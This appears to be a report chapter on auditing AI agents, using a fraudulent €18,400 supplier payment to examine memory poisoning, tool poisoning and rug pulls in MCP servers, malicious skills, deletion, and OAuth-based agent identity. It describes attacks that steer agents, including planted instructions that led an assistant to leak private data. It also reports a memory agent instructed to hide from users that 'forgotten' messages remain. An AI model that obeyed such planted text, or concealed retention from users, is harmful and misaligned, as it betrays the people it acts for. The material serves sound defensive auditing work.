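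Goel and colleagues found that rules on what a memory system may store and rules on what it may return both improved resistance to poisoning. The rules on what it may return also reduced inappropriate disclosures but made the agent less helpful.

Hossain and colleagues tested five models, none of them among today's strongest. A stronger model might question a note that singles out one region, but it would have less reason to question a plausible account number, since nothing in the number shows whether it is false.

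### Replaying the payment without the false entry

Tracing shows where the false entry came from, and the retrieval record shows that the model received it, but neither shows that the entry changed the decision. To test this, the auditor can rebuild the text the model received on Tuesday, connect the agent to a dummy payment tool, and run the decision repeatedly with and without the entry. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the email, the other five entries and the tool descriptions, which can contain hidden instructions.

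Say the agent pays the new account in 46 of 50 runs with the entry (p₁ = 0.92) and in 9 of 50 runs without it (p₀ = 0.18). The difference is 74 percentage points. With n = 50 runs of each kind, its standard error is

√(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₀(1−p₀)/n) = √(0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.18 × 0.82/50) ≈ 0.067

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61 to 87 percentage points, so the entry clearly makes the payment more likely.

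The auditor can be less certain about Tuesday itself, because the agent sometimes pays without the entry. The share of payments in excess of that background rate is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (0.92 − 0.18)/0.92 ≈ 0.80

The agent would therefore be expected to make about 80% fewer payments without the entry. The auditor can report that the entry probably caused the loss, but not that the agent would have refused to pay without it.

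The uncertainty arises because a model chooses its words partly at random. Reducing the randomness in its settings helps, but a hosted model can still give different answers to the same text. Comparing one run with the entry to one without it would therefore be almost useless. If the entry had no effect and the agent paid half the time, it would still pay with the entry and not pay without it in one out of four such comparisons, wrongly suggesting that the entry caused the payment.

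The experiments by Hossain and colleagues show such variation. In one series, the small model decided 30 of 40 claims correctly with no attack, and 37 when the researchers attacked but the checking program discarded the false note. The note could not have influenced either result, so the difference was most likely chance.

Small effects take many more runs to measure. If the agent pays about half the time with or without the stored entry, the auditor needs around 770 runs with it and 770 without it to measure the difference to within five percentage points. That is practical for one disputed payment, but not for every entry behind every payment in a year.

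The result also depends on how the auditor removes the entry. Deleting it from the model's input leaves five entries and tests whether the false sentence itself influenced the model. If the auditor instead deletes it from the database and repeats the search, another entry can take its place, which can reveal that the false entry had crowded out something useful, such as a warning about fraudulent emails.

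If the program had already copied the new account number into a supplier summary, the auditor would have to remove the original entry and everything derived from it, because removing the entry alone might not change the decision. If the buyer never saved the six entries that the database returned, or the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor can only approximate Tuesday's decision.

### Testing deletion and separation between users

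After finding the false entry, the buyer will want to delete it everywhere. To test whether deletion works, an auditor can add an invented supplier with a unique account number, let the agent use it for several weeks, and then ask for its removal. The auditor then searches for the number in the database, its search index, the summaries, the caches and the backups, and gives the agent a task that would reveal whether it still has the number. The auditor should repeat both checks after the next round of summarising, since the agent could learn the number again from an old email.

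The available reports suggest that copies of deleted data often survive. Tokenfeed, summarising a study of agent memory, reports that after researchers deleted the raw data, they could still recover the information from summaries in about 20% of cases. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, found in OpenAI's help pages that a memory summary can outlast the deleted ChatGPT conversation behind it by 30 days. A user who saw the conversation disappear would assume the deletion was complete. Such a delay may be reasonable, but an auditor who tested only on the first day would record a failed deletion.

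Some systems keep copies on purpose. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes an agent that "forgets" a bulky tool result by replacing it with a short note and moving the original to an archive. In one trial, which consisted of a debugging task and then an unrelated programming task, this halved the total text sent to the model. The method is a sensible way to save money and it preserves evidence, but it would not satisfy a supplier's request for erasure, because the original remains in the archive.

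Testing the separation between users works in much the same way. The auditor gives the agent a unique fact while acting as one user, then tries to obtain it as another. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that an agent posted a chief executive's bank balances and spending in the company's messaging system after several agents had shared one cloud computer. A test of the memory database alone might not have revealed this, so the auditor should also check shared files, computers and message channels.

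The buyer should also ask whether the bookkeeping firm's agent keeps what it remembers about each client separate. No published benchmark in *HEAMS* would test this, because the suite covers only one person's memory in conversations, without complex tool use.

### Erasing personal data and keeping evidence

Memory raises the same privacy problem as logs, since people may want their details erased while an auditor still needs them to investigate a loss. *Always-On Agents* notes that an unchangeable record of each entry's origin makes auditing easier and deletion harder, and finds that researchers have not reconciled these two needs.

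The EU's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so the buyer can probably keep the email and the false entry while it pursues the thief. An indefinite archive of everything its suppliers ever wrote would be harder to justify. Courts can also overrule a deletion request. According to Hidden Layer's *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, a US judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chat logs for a copyright case, including chats that users had asked it to erase.

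A company can keep evidence lawfully and still mislead people about it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that people can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. TIME reviewed the agent's internal instructions and reported in October that a request to forget does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information. The instructions tell Muse not to mention that the original messages may remain visible in the chat. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that users stay in control of what Muse remembers.

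WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a later press release about the work by Goel and colleagues, mentions an investigation from that week in which an agent's "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them. The investigation is unnamed but is almost certainly TIME's. TIME described nearly the reverse, in which the message may stay visible while the agent is supposed to forget what it learned from it. TIME based this on the instructions, which show how Meta wants Muse to answer but not what remains on Meta's servers.

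The buyer could avoid this confusion by treating withdrawal and destruction as separate operations. Withdrawal stops the agent from retrieving an entry, and should happen as soon as somebody questions the entry. Destruction removes every copy, and can wait if the buyer has a legal reason to keep one. Until then, the buyer can hold that copy in a restricted archive with an expiry date and a log of who opens it. The buyer should tell whoever asked for erasure which operation has taken place and when the other will follow.

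### What this means for the three views

Extending existing standards could cover much of this work. Auditors already test who can change a record, whether deletion works and whether one customer can see another's data. A standard could also lead developers to check memory entries, which none of the three toolkits did by default. But the usual tests of access and retention would not have required the buyer to save what its database returned on Tuesday, which the replay depends on.

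Memory is therefore one of the strongest reasons to build agents that keep better records. If the agent did not record where the false entry came from and what the model received, an auditor can suspect the entry but has little chance of showing that it affected the action. As with other agent logs, nobody has yet shown that these records improve auditors' findings.

To be independent, an auditing agent should get the supplier's bank details from a source the purchasing agent can't write to, such as the accounting system or a phone call to the supplier. If it looked up the supplier in the same memory database, it would find the account ending in 4471 and report that the payment matched. Using another developer's model might not help, since all five models in the benefits experiments followed the false note.

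## Tools and data sources: what could the agent reach, and has it changed?

Tuesday's payment could have gone wrong even with a clean memory database. Suppose that over the weekend the payment company changed its payment tool's description from "Pays a supplier at the account on file" to "Pays a supplier at the account shown on the latest invoice", without changing the code. An auditor who compared software versions would find no difference between Friday and Tuesday, but the model would have read the new description and might have acted on it.

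### How a description reaches the model

The buyer's client copies the payment company's list of tools, with their descriptions, into the model's context, next to the supplier's email and the memory entries. The model uses all of this to fill in a tool call's arguments, such as the payee and the amount, and the client then adds the call's result to the same context. The Model Context Protocol lets a client reuse a list of tools for a period the server sets, five minutes in the specification's example.

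A model uses a tool's description to decide when and how to call it, so new wording can change which tool the model picks and what it writes in the arguments. By contrast, changing a payment service's manual doesn't change how an ordinary program calls the service. Attackers exploit the model's reliance on descriptions by hiding instructions in them, a technique called tool poisoning. In a "rug pull", a server is harmless until customers have approved it and then becomes malicious.

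Permissions offer limited protection. The token and the buyer's confirmation rule limit which calls go through, but neither checks the instructions to the model in the description.

A server can also attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that repeating a call is safe. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Clients must therefore distrust hints unless they trust the server, and should assume that a tool without hints may be destructive. An auditor can test whether each tool behaves as its hints describe.

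### Inventory, and declared against observed access

The audit starts with a list of every tool the agent can reach, with each tool's owner, version and permissions. This list can be hard to compile. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) describes a composite company with about 50 server addresses and 100 tools. One product alone has seven addresses for testing, staging and live use. The company's connection list doesn't show who owns each address or which ones may handle live data. Nwodo and Garg would record these details, along with the sensitivity of the data and the protocol version.

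The version matters because the buyer's servers may not all follow the July rules. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) points out that MCP sets no date for retiring older versions. The inventory should also identify each server by its address, since MCP doesn't guarantee that server names are unique.

Next, the auditor compares the access listed in the inventory with the access the agent has used. If the purchasing agent can call 31 tools but called only six last quarter, the buyer should have a reason for keeping the other 25. Use of unlisted access is more serious. If the accounting system's history shows edits made through a supplier lookup listed as "read-only", the inventory is wrong and the agent had more power than anyone approved.

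The agent's log can't reveal all such access. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that malicious servers posing as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges started stealing data on Windows computers before the agent's first tool call. A complete log of tool calls would have shown nothing unusual, so the auditor also needs the computer's own records of programs and network connections.

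### Checking for changes after approval

According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. MCP lets a server notify clients when its tool list changes, but a dishonest operator has no reason to send the notice. The buyer's program can detect changes by saving a digest of each definition at approval and comparing it with the digest of that tool's definition in every new list. If the digests differ, the program blocks the tool until someone has read the new definition.

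The program has to format the text the same way each time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a check that produced 34 false alarms in 781 comparisons because it didn't remove surrounding spaces before computing the digests.

The auditor can't rely on the public registry for old tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry has no field for them. The auditor can ask the server for a fresh list, but MCP allows the list to depend on the access token, so a hostile server could recognise the auditor's token and return harmless descriptions. The best evidence is therefore the copy of the definitions that the buyer's own program saved when the model read them.

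A fixed version number does not guarantee that a tool is unchanged. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which servers fixed to a single version still installed new versions of packages they depended on. In September, security researchers disclosed a flaw in four coding agents, which fetched the approved version of a plugin but never checked that the files they received matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). An auditor should compute digests of the installed files and their dependencies.

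The buyer can't inspect the payment company's files, but it can test how the server behaves. *ProbeID* (2026) sends a tool the same harmless requests at intervals and compares the answers. Over 77 days, seven tools on 16 servers began giving different answers although the recorded server versions stayed the same. An eighth tool seemed to change only because someone had altered the computer running the test. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, checking tools before use cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. Such tests suit lookups better than payments, which would need a dummy account.

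### Tools that are safe alone and harmful together

A tool that reads email, a tool that reads supplier contracts and a tool that sends messages can each pass a review. Together, they let an attacker steal a contract by emailing instructions for the agent to find it and send it out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Model Context Protocol concludes that risk depends on the whole session, because users often combine tools from several servers.

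With 31 tools, there are 465 possible pairs and 4,495 groups of three, too many to test by hand. The auditor can instead label each tool by what it can do, such as reading private data or moving money, and test only the dangerous combinations. The order of the calls also matters. Sending a message is more dangerous after the agent has read a contract, because the message could leak what the contract says.

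Researchers have found the same problem with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026), an AI-written summary of one study, describes attacks split across several skills that each look harmless. The attacks got past scanners that examined one skill at a time.

Data sources need a similar review, because the model may follow instructions in anything it retrieves. The purchasing agent reads invoices, email, accounting notes and the payment tool's results. For each source, the auditor should find out who can write to it, then plant a harmless instruction there, such as a request to add a certain word to the daily summary. If the word appears in the summary, instructions in that source can influence the agent. The buyer could then require confirmation for any payment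 the agent makes after reading that source.

### What a bill of materials leaves out

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses a faulty one. For AI systems, the list also includes models and training data, which the common formats CycloneDX and SPDX support. For the buyer's agent, it could name the model, the MCP client software and the memory database.

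Companies usually produce the list when they build or release a program, but the purchasing agent receives its tools from a server while it runs. The list might include the payment server's address, but it would omit the tools the server offered on Tuesday, their descriptions and which one the model chose. It would also omit the other company's agent if the purchasing agent found that agent through an agent card that day.

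Analysing the agent's code has the same limitation. *AgentFlow* (2026) graphs an agent program's dependencies without running it. Such a graph can show that the code connects to the payment server, but it can't show the server's list, which isn't in the code. The buyer could supply the missing information by attaching a run-time supplement to each session, containing the full text and digests of the tool definitions and skills the agent loaded.

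### What scans of servers and skills have found

Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), the scanner behind the 617 findings in six projects, marks text from users or the model as untrusted and follows it through the code. It looks for steps that make the text safe and checks whether the text reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90. If the scanner finds a cleaning step, it multiplies this by 0.20. The result, 0.18, is below the cut-off of 0.30, so the scanner hides the finding. An auditor who looked only at visible findings would miss a tool whose cleaning step didn't work.

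Agent Audit also looks for exposed passwords, excessive privileges and risky MCP settings. It can connect to a running server and search the tool descriptions for hidden instructions without calling any tools. Its 57 rules cover all ten categories in a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Supply-chain risks have the most rules, with ten, followed by tool misuse and identity or privilege problems, with nine each. Other categories include hijacked goals, poisoned memory and failures that spread between agents. The scanner may still miss some risks in these categories, such as a false memory entry that doesn't exist until the agent is running.

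A scan's results mean little without its error rate. The table compares four scans. One is a small company's check of the skills its own agents load, reported in Workloft's *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026).

| Scan | Sample | Method | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 22 code samples with 42 known flaws | Agent Audit | Found 40 flaws, with 6 false alarms |
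| Nian and colleagues | 18,899 skills from the ClawHub marketplace | Agent Audit | None reported |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | 31 text patterns | 165 of 294 checked findings were real |
| Workloft | 107 skills, plugins and sets of settings | NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 269 of 276 serious findings were false alarms |

Agent Audit did well on known flaws. Two general-purpose scanners found only 10 and 11 of them, though without false alarms. But the researchers built both the tool and the test, and the tool mainly reads Python and can't follow text from one function to another. Nian and colleagues present the scan of 18,899 skills as validation of the tool, yet they give no results from it. The scan is therefore evidence that the tool can run on a large collection, but its accuracy there is unknown.

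Kraishan hand-checked a sample of the scanner's findings to measure its accuracy, the share of findings that were real. Accuracy ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for code that might let an attacker run commands. To estimate how common each weakness is, Kraishan multiplied the share of servers flagged for it by the accuracy for that weakness. For example, the scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for accepting network connections without authentication, and 71% of the checked findings were real, which gives about 6.8%. For all serious weaknesses, the correction lowered the share of servers from 11.1% to about 7.6%. These estimates don't account for problems the scanner missed, and only one person labelled the findings. The sample included no tool poisoning, so the error rates don't cover the hidden instructions an auditor of the payment tool would worry about.

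The same study found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed silently, for example with a rewritten description but the same identifiers. These servers had almost three times the odds of a serious finding. Many of the changes were probably harmless, and actively developed projects may simply have more code to flag. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name.

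At Workloft, none of the 276 serious findings was malicious. The scanner flagged documentation, test files and security rules that quoted an attack to block it. It also blocked nine of ten harmful skills the company had planted. A scanner like this can be useful before installation, but somebody has to read the findings, and a clean result doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe.

### A skill that changed after approval

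In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed how a skill can get past review. It published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then replaced the content at the address.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the case through GitHub's public record, including the request to add the skill, the review and the file itself. The claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents comes from AIR, which sells security products. The case was a test, but criminals use a similar method. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials.

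The file the reviewers had approved didn't change, so the skill's digest and version number would have been the same before and after the switch. To catch the change, the buyer would have had to save the content at the address on each visit, or forbid skills from fetching instructions at all, which is easier to audit.

### Who should keep the log?

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, written for the privacy association IAPP in September, software engineer Kapil Duraphe says the July version of MCP improved access control by letting companies decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems. But Duraphe argues that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, so a company may be unable to find out what an agent did and who authorised it.

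The criticism is only partly right about tracing. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes standard names for the fields that carry a trace identifier. A trace can follow a call from the buyer's application to the server and on to any systems the server calls, according to the description of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This would help an auditor match the buyer's record of Tuesday's payment with the payment company's, provided both companies pass the identifier on and keep it.

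Duraphe is right about logging. The specification recommends that clients log tool use for audits, but it doesn't prescribe a format, a list of fields or how long to keep the logs. The July version also deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which may be removed from the end of July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its removal would be a limited loss, because the feature only carried messages from servers to clients and was never a complete audit trail.

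The protocol's maintainers think logging belongs outside the protocol. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argues that established tools such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, already handle logging better, and that each extra feature adds work for every client and server. Another reason to leave logs to the application is that the payment company's server never receives the email, the memory entries or any approval behind a payment.

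That is a good reason to store the log in the application, but companies could still agree on what it should contain. Nwodo and Garg propose a minimum record for each request, including the people and agents behind it, the tool, the arguments, the policy decision, the result and the trace identifier. They warn that traces alone aren't enough, because monitoring systems often keep only a sample of them for a short time. But their minimum record omits the tool's description, so a buyer who followed it exactly couldn't show what the model had read about the payment tool on Tuesday.

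A shared log format doesn't seem close. *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that an earlier roadmap listed audit trails as a gap and left that gap to optional extensions. The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) plans the next release for 30 March 2027 and lists no work on audit logs. It does include work on letting clients discover tools as they need them, so two sessions on the same day could load different tools. That would make it more important to save the model's input from each session.

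### Periodic or continuous review

How often the buyer should review its tools depends on how often they change. Bharti followed the official registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Multiplying up the typical daily rate of 1.465% would have given a much higher figure:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The calculation wrongly assumes that each change affects a new server. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, and three-quarters of servers never changed. If the buyer used 20 typical servers that changed independently, there would still be about a 92% chance (1 − 0.881²⁰) that at least one would change within a month.

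With a review every three months, a change would go unnoticed for about 45 days on average, during which the agent would make about 320 payments at its rate of 212 a month. Reviewing only the servers that had changed most in the past would save work but miss too many changes. When Bharti tested this approach with capacity to review 5% of servers, it caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, and it couldn't rank new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and periodically sweeping the whole registry.

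The buyer therefore needs an automatic comparison each time the client fetches a list, and a person to read whatever has changed. But Bharti's figures cover registry entries, whose descriptions have at most 100 characters, not the longer tool descriptions that models read. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked the tools themselves and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Neither figure shows how many changes would make an agent do something harmful.

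Researchers could compare monthly, quarterly and continuous reviews by saving the live definitions of several hundred servers over a year, sending each server regular test requests, and running the same agent tasks with the old and new versions. They could then measure how many harmful changes each review schedule would have caught, how quickly, and with how many hours of staff time. If nearly all the harmful changes altered a digest, automatic comparison would be enough between occasional full reviews. If many left the digest unchanged, as the switch in AIR's skill did, the buyer would also need to keep testing how its tools behave.

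## Agent identity: who acted, and on whose authority?

Suppose the buyer had given its purchasing agent an accounts clerk's login for the payment company. On Tuesday at 10:04, while the clerk was out of the office, the agent signed in and released €18,400. The payment company recorded the clerk as the person who did it. The buyer's own log might contain the matching tool call, but an investigator who had only the payment company's records would see no sign of the agent.

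Borrowed logins can also hide a broken control. If the agent drafts payments with the clerk's login and releases them with the finance manager's, an auditor testing the rule that two people must handle every payment will see two people's logins and conclude that the rule works.

Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes the most common shortcut as letting an agent borrow a user's session, which gives the agent all of that user's permissions, however narrow its task. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, warns of the same problem when people run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities and another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, fixed secret strings that work for any program that has them.

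### Four facts to establish

Giving the purchasing agent its own account would keep the clerk's name out of the record, but the auditor needs more than the agent's name.

| Fact | Evidence for Tuesday's payment | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | An identifier in the buyer's register of agents | Several agents share one key |
| Which running instance | A short-lived certificate issued to that process | All copies of the agent use one name |
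| For whom it acted | The person or company named in the token, and a record of the instruction | The token names somebody who never asked for the payment |
| What it was permitted to do | The token's permissions and the payment company's rules that day | The permissions were valid but far too broad |

The instance matters when the buyer runs several copies of the agent at busy times. If an attacker altered the computer that one copy ran on, the auditor has to know whether that copy made the payment.

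An action can be illegitimate even when the record correctly names who took it and on whose authority. Kalyanasundaram describes a May 2025 case in which security researchers planted instructions in a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI assistant that read the post copied out data from its user's private projects, which it had permission to read. Kalyanasundaram argues that an access token with narrower permissions would have limited the damage even though the planted instructions worked.

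### A token that names the person and the agent

OAuth is the standard that lets people give an app access to data such as their calendar without sharing a password, and MCP uses it for access to tools. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth so that a program can exchange one token for another.

Say the clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice. The agent's software sends the payment company's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, one token that represents the clerk and another that represents the agent. It also requests the permissions it needs for this job. If the server's rules allow the exchange, it returns a new signed token. In simplified form, the token might contain:

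```
{
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-company",
  "scope": "pay-supplier",
  "exp": "Tuesday 11:00"
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) is the agent using it. The other fields specify which service should accept the token, what the token permits and when it expires. The payment company can now record that the purchasing agent paid the invoice on the clerk's behalf.

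The standard calls this delegation, but it also supports impersonation, in which the new token omits "act" and the payment company again sees only the clerk. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim to support RFC 8693 while its agents act under employees' names, so the auditor should ask to see a token and check whether it includes "act".

Even a token that names both the clerk and the agent may be misleading. A supplier's email triggered Tuesday's payment, and no employee had asked for it. If the buyer's program always put the clerk in "sub", the token would wrongly suggest that the clerk had ordered the payment. Kalyanasundaram distinguishes delegated access, in which an agent acts for a user, from autonomous operation, in which it uses its own permissions. When an email triggers a payment, the token should name the agent as the subject, and the auditor should look up who is responsible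 for the agent.

The token also doesn't show what the clerk agreed to. The permission "pay-supplier" covers any account and any amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can make a token's permissions specific enough to allow only one payment of €18,400 to one account. This would have helped on Tuesday only if the account number in the token had come from the accounting system. If it had come from the invoice, the token would have authorised the payment to the thief.

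Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever has them. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. If a thief used a copy of the purchasing agent's token, the payment company would still record the agent as the actor. DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, and the software has to prove that it holds the key each time it uses the token. This proof lets the auditor conclude that something with access to the agent's key made the request, and it is much stronger evidence than the name in the token.

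### What happens when a second agent joins

Now suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent needs to fetch the original receipt from the payment company. It exchanges the purchasing agent's token for a new one:

```
{
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": {
    "sub": "filing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-company",
  "scope": "read-receipt",
  "exp": "Tuesday 11:30"
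}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the agent making the request, and each inner one identifies an earlier agent. An auditor would conclude from this token that the clerk's authority passed to the purchasing agent and then to the filing agent.

The payment company doesn't have to act on any of that history. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier actors are "informational only" and that the standard has no method for preserving or checking the chain of actors. An authorisation server could leave the purchasing agent out of the second token, and the payment company couldn't tell.

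The number of layers isn't a reliable count of handoffs either. If the purchasing agent exchanges its own token twice, some servers list it twice, and the standard doesn't specify whether they should. An auditor therefore needs the authorisation server's record of each exchange to confirm what the final token appears to show.

Permissions should narrow with each delegation. The clerk can pay suppliers, the purchasing agent can pay only this one, and the filing agent can only read the receipt. Otsuka and colleagues treat this narrowing as the defining constraint on delegation. They identify the lack of a deployed standard for verifying longer chains as the main gap in accountability. The auditor can test the narrowing by having the filing agent request permission to make a payment. The server should refuse, even if the clerk has that permission.

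### Which copy was running

Workload identity identifies a running program, or workload, rather than a person. The most established system is SPIFFE, an open standard for issuing these identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, issues a credential only after checking properties of the requesting process, such as which machine it runs on and which program started it. The credential expires quickly, so a stolen copy is useful only briefly. The IETF's WIMSE group is extending the idea to workloads that communicate across different systems.

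Otsuka and colleagues rate this as the most mature part of agent identity and write that it can distinguish thousands of copies of an agent running at the same time. In practice, that depends on how the company assigns names. If the buyer gives all three copies of its agent the same SPIFFE name, the auditor will also need the certificate's serial number or the machine's records to find the copy that paid.

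Like attestation, a workload credential shows which program was running, but not whether it was following an attacker's instructions. It also doesn't identify the user. Kalyanasundaram would combine it with transaction tokens, a proposed format that carries the identities of the user and the acting agent from one service to the next.

### Registries and revocation

An identifier is useful only if somebody can look it up. Kalyanasundaram recommends that companies register each agent with its purpose, its model version and a person or team who is liable for it. They could store this in SCIM, an existing standard for creating and removing accounts across systems. The buyer could then list every agent that the finance department owns, and the auditor could compare that list with the names in a month of tokens and ask for an explanation of any name without an entry.

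Such a register works only inside the company that keeps it. The payment company can check that a token is genuine, but it can't look up the filing agent's owner unless the bookkeeping firm provides that information. Governments have the same problem internally. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

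Registers also have to deal with the removal of access. When the buyer discovers the theft and withdraws the purchasing agent's access, the agents further along the chain may keep theirs, because RFC 8693 leaves each implementation to decide whether cancelling a token also invalidates the tokens exchanged for it. Descope, an identity vendor, points out that the original token also stays valid after an exchange.

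Suppose every token lasts an hour. At 9:59, the purchasing agent exchanges the clerk's token for a new one, and at 10:00 the buyer cancels the clerk's token. The new token still works, so at 10:58 the filing agent exchanges it for its own, which lasts until 11:58. Each further agent could add almost another hour. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from one theft, but they don't limit how long a chain of exchanges can continue.

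The authorisation server can prevent this by refusing to issue any token that outlasts the one it came from, or by recording which token each one came from and cancelling related tokens together. Kalyanasundaram wants the same rule for agents, so that retiring one also removes its sub-agents and their delegations. The buyer can't retire the bookkeeping firm's agent, but it can withdraw the authority it gave that agent. An auditor can check this in an afternoon by delegating a harmless task through two test agents, revoking the first one's access and timing how long the second keeps working.

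### NIST's concept paper and blog posts

In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products, proposed a project on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how companies should identify agents, manage their keys and delegate authority to them, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They also asked how agents can log their actions and intent so that outsiders can verify them, and how to ensure non-repudiation, so that nobody can credibly deny an action later. They want each action bound "back to human authorization".

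Tying the action to the agent is easier than tying it to a person. If the agent signs the payment request with a key that only it holds, the buyer can hardly claim that another program sent it. But a person can approve a request without reading it. NIST's August post compares this to attacks in which criminals send login requests until a tired user accepts one. An agent that constantly asks for permission can similarly get its users into the habit of clicking "allow". The clerk's signed approval would prove that the clerk clicked, but not that the clerk noticed the new account number. The buyer could strengthen the evidence by saving what the approval screen displayed and how long the clerk had it open, since forty approvals in two minutes would suggest that the clerk wasn't reading them.

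The same post warns about elicitation, an MCP feature that can ask the user for more information during a task. If the user enters a password, the agent can impersonate the user again, whatever identity the company gave it. MCP's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information.

The concept paper focuses on agents inside a company and, at least at first, excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The buyer's purchasing agent is in scope. The bookkeeping firm's agent may be too, depending on how far the buyer trusts and controls it. The planned result is a practice guide with example systems, and the paper lists OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP among the possible standards.

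In the meantime, NIST has given advice on its blog. In the August post, it advises companies to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, and to keep permissions narrow and short-lived. NIST also promised a further post on principles for durable agent design, which Booth and three colleagues published on 27 October. The buyer can use this advice when designing its agent, but an auditor can't certify a company against a blog post.

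### Extending OAuth or designing a new protocol

Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity vendor WSO2, argues that companies should extend the standards they already use and add new mechanisms only as a last resort. OAuth has had two decades of testing against real attacks, and it can express both delegated and autonomous access. NIST's August post takes a similar position. The payment company already issues OAuth tokens to MCP clients, so extending OAuth would also require less new software.

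Several proposals follow this approach, including two Internet-Drafts. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make the "act" field consistent across token types and label what kind of entity each actor is. A draft by Prasad and colleagues would add rules for preserving and verifying the whole chain. Flanagan reports that the OAuth working group held a series of meetings this autumn on whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

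Otsuka and colleagues think extending human identity systems to agents is the wrong approach. Those systems assume a continuous person with a stable body and legal standing, while an agent's parts can all change and anyone with the files can copy it. They conclude that agent identity needs a design "from first principles". Their best practical evidence is that OAuth handles one handoff well but not a long chain. That is a real weakness, but Prasad and colleagues try to fix it in their draft without replacing OAuth. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that a model can respond differently to the same input. That difficulty would remain under any protocol, because nobody can tell from a credential what its holder will do.

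Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth, and they fall on opposite sides of this debate. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version extends OAuth for agents that deal with people by phone or text message, where nobody can open a login page. The agent collects identifying details in conversation and exchanges them for a token. If the model mishears or invents a detail, the agent could get access to the wrong person's account. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a new protocol instead. Each agent signs its requests with its own key, so it doesn't have to register with every service in advance. A buyer whose vendor advertises "AAuth support" should ask which one it means.

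SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, has asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with a model in which agents carry signed credentials that define what they may do. A service can check such a credential without contacting a shared identity provider. Kalyanasundaram also favours signed credentials between organisations, so the two camps disagree more about the buyer's own agent than about the bookkeeping firm's. SpruceID wants the comparison to cover security, scalability and running costs. Auditors would also benefit from measuring how often an outsider can reconstruct who authorised a payment after one company in the chain has lost its logs.

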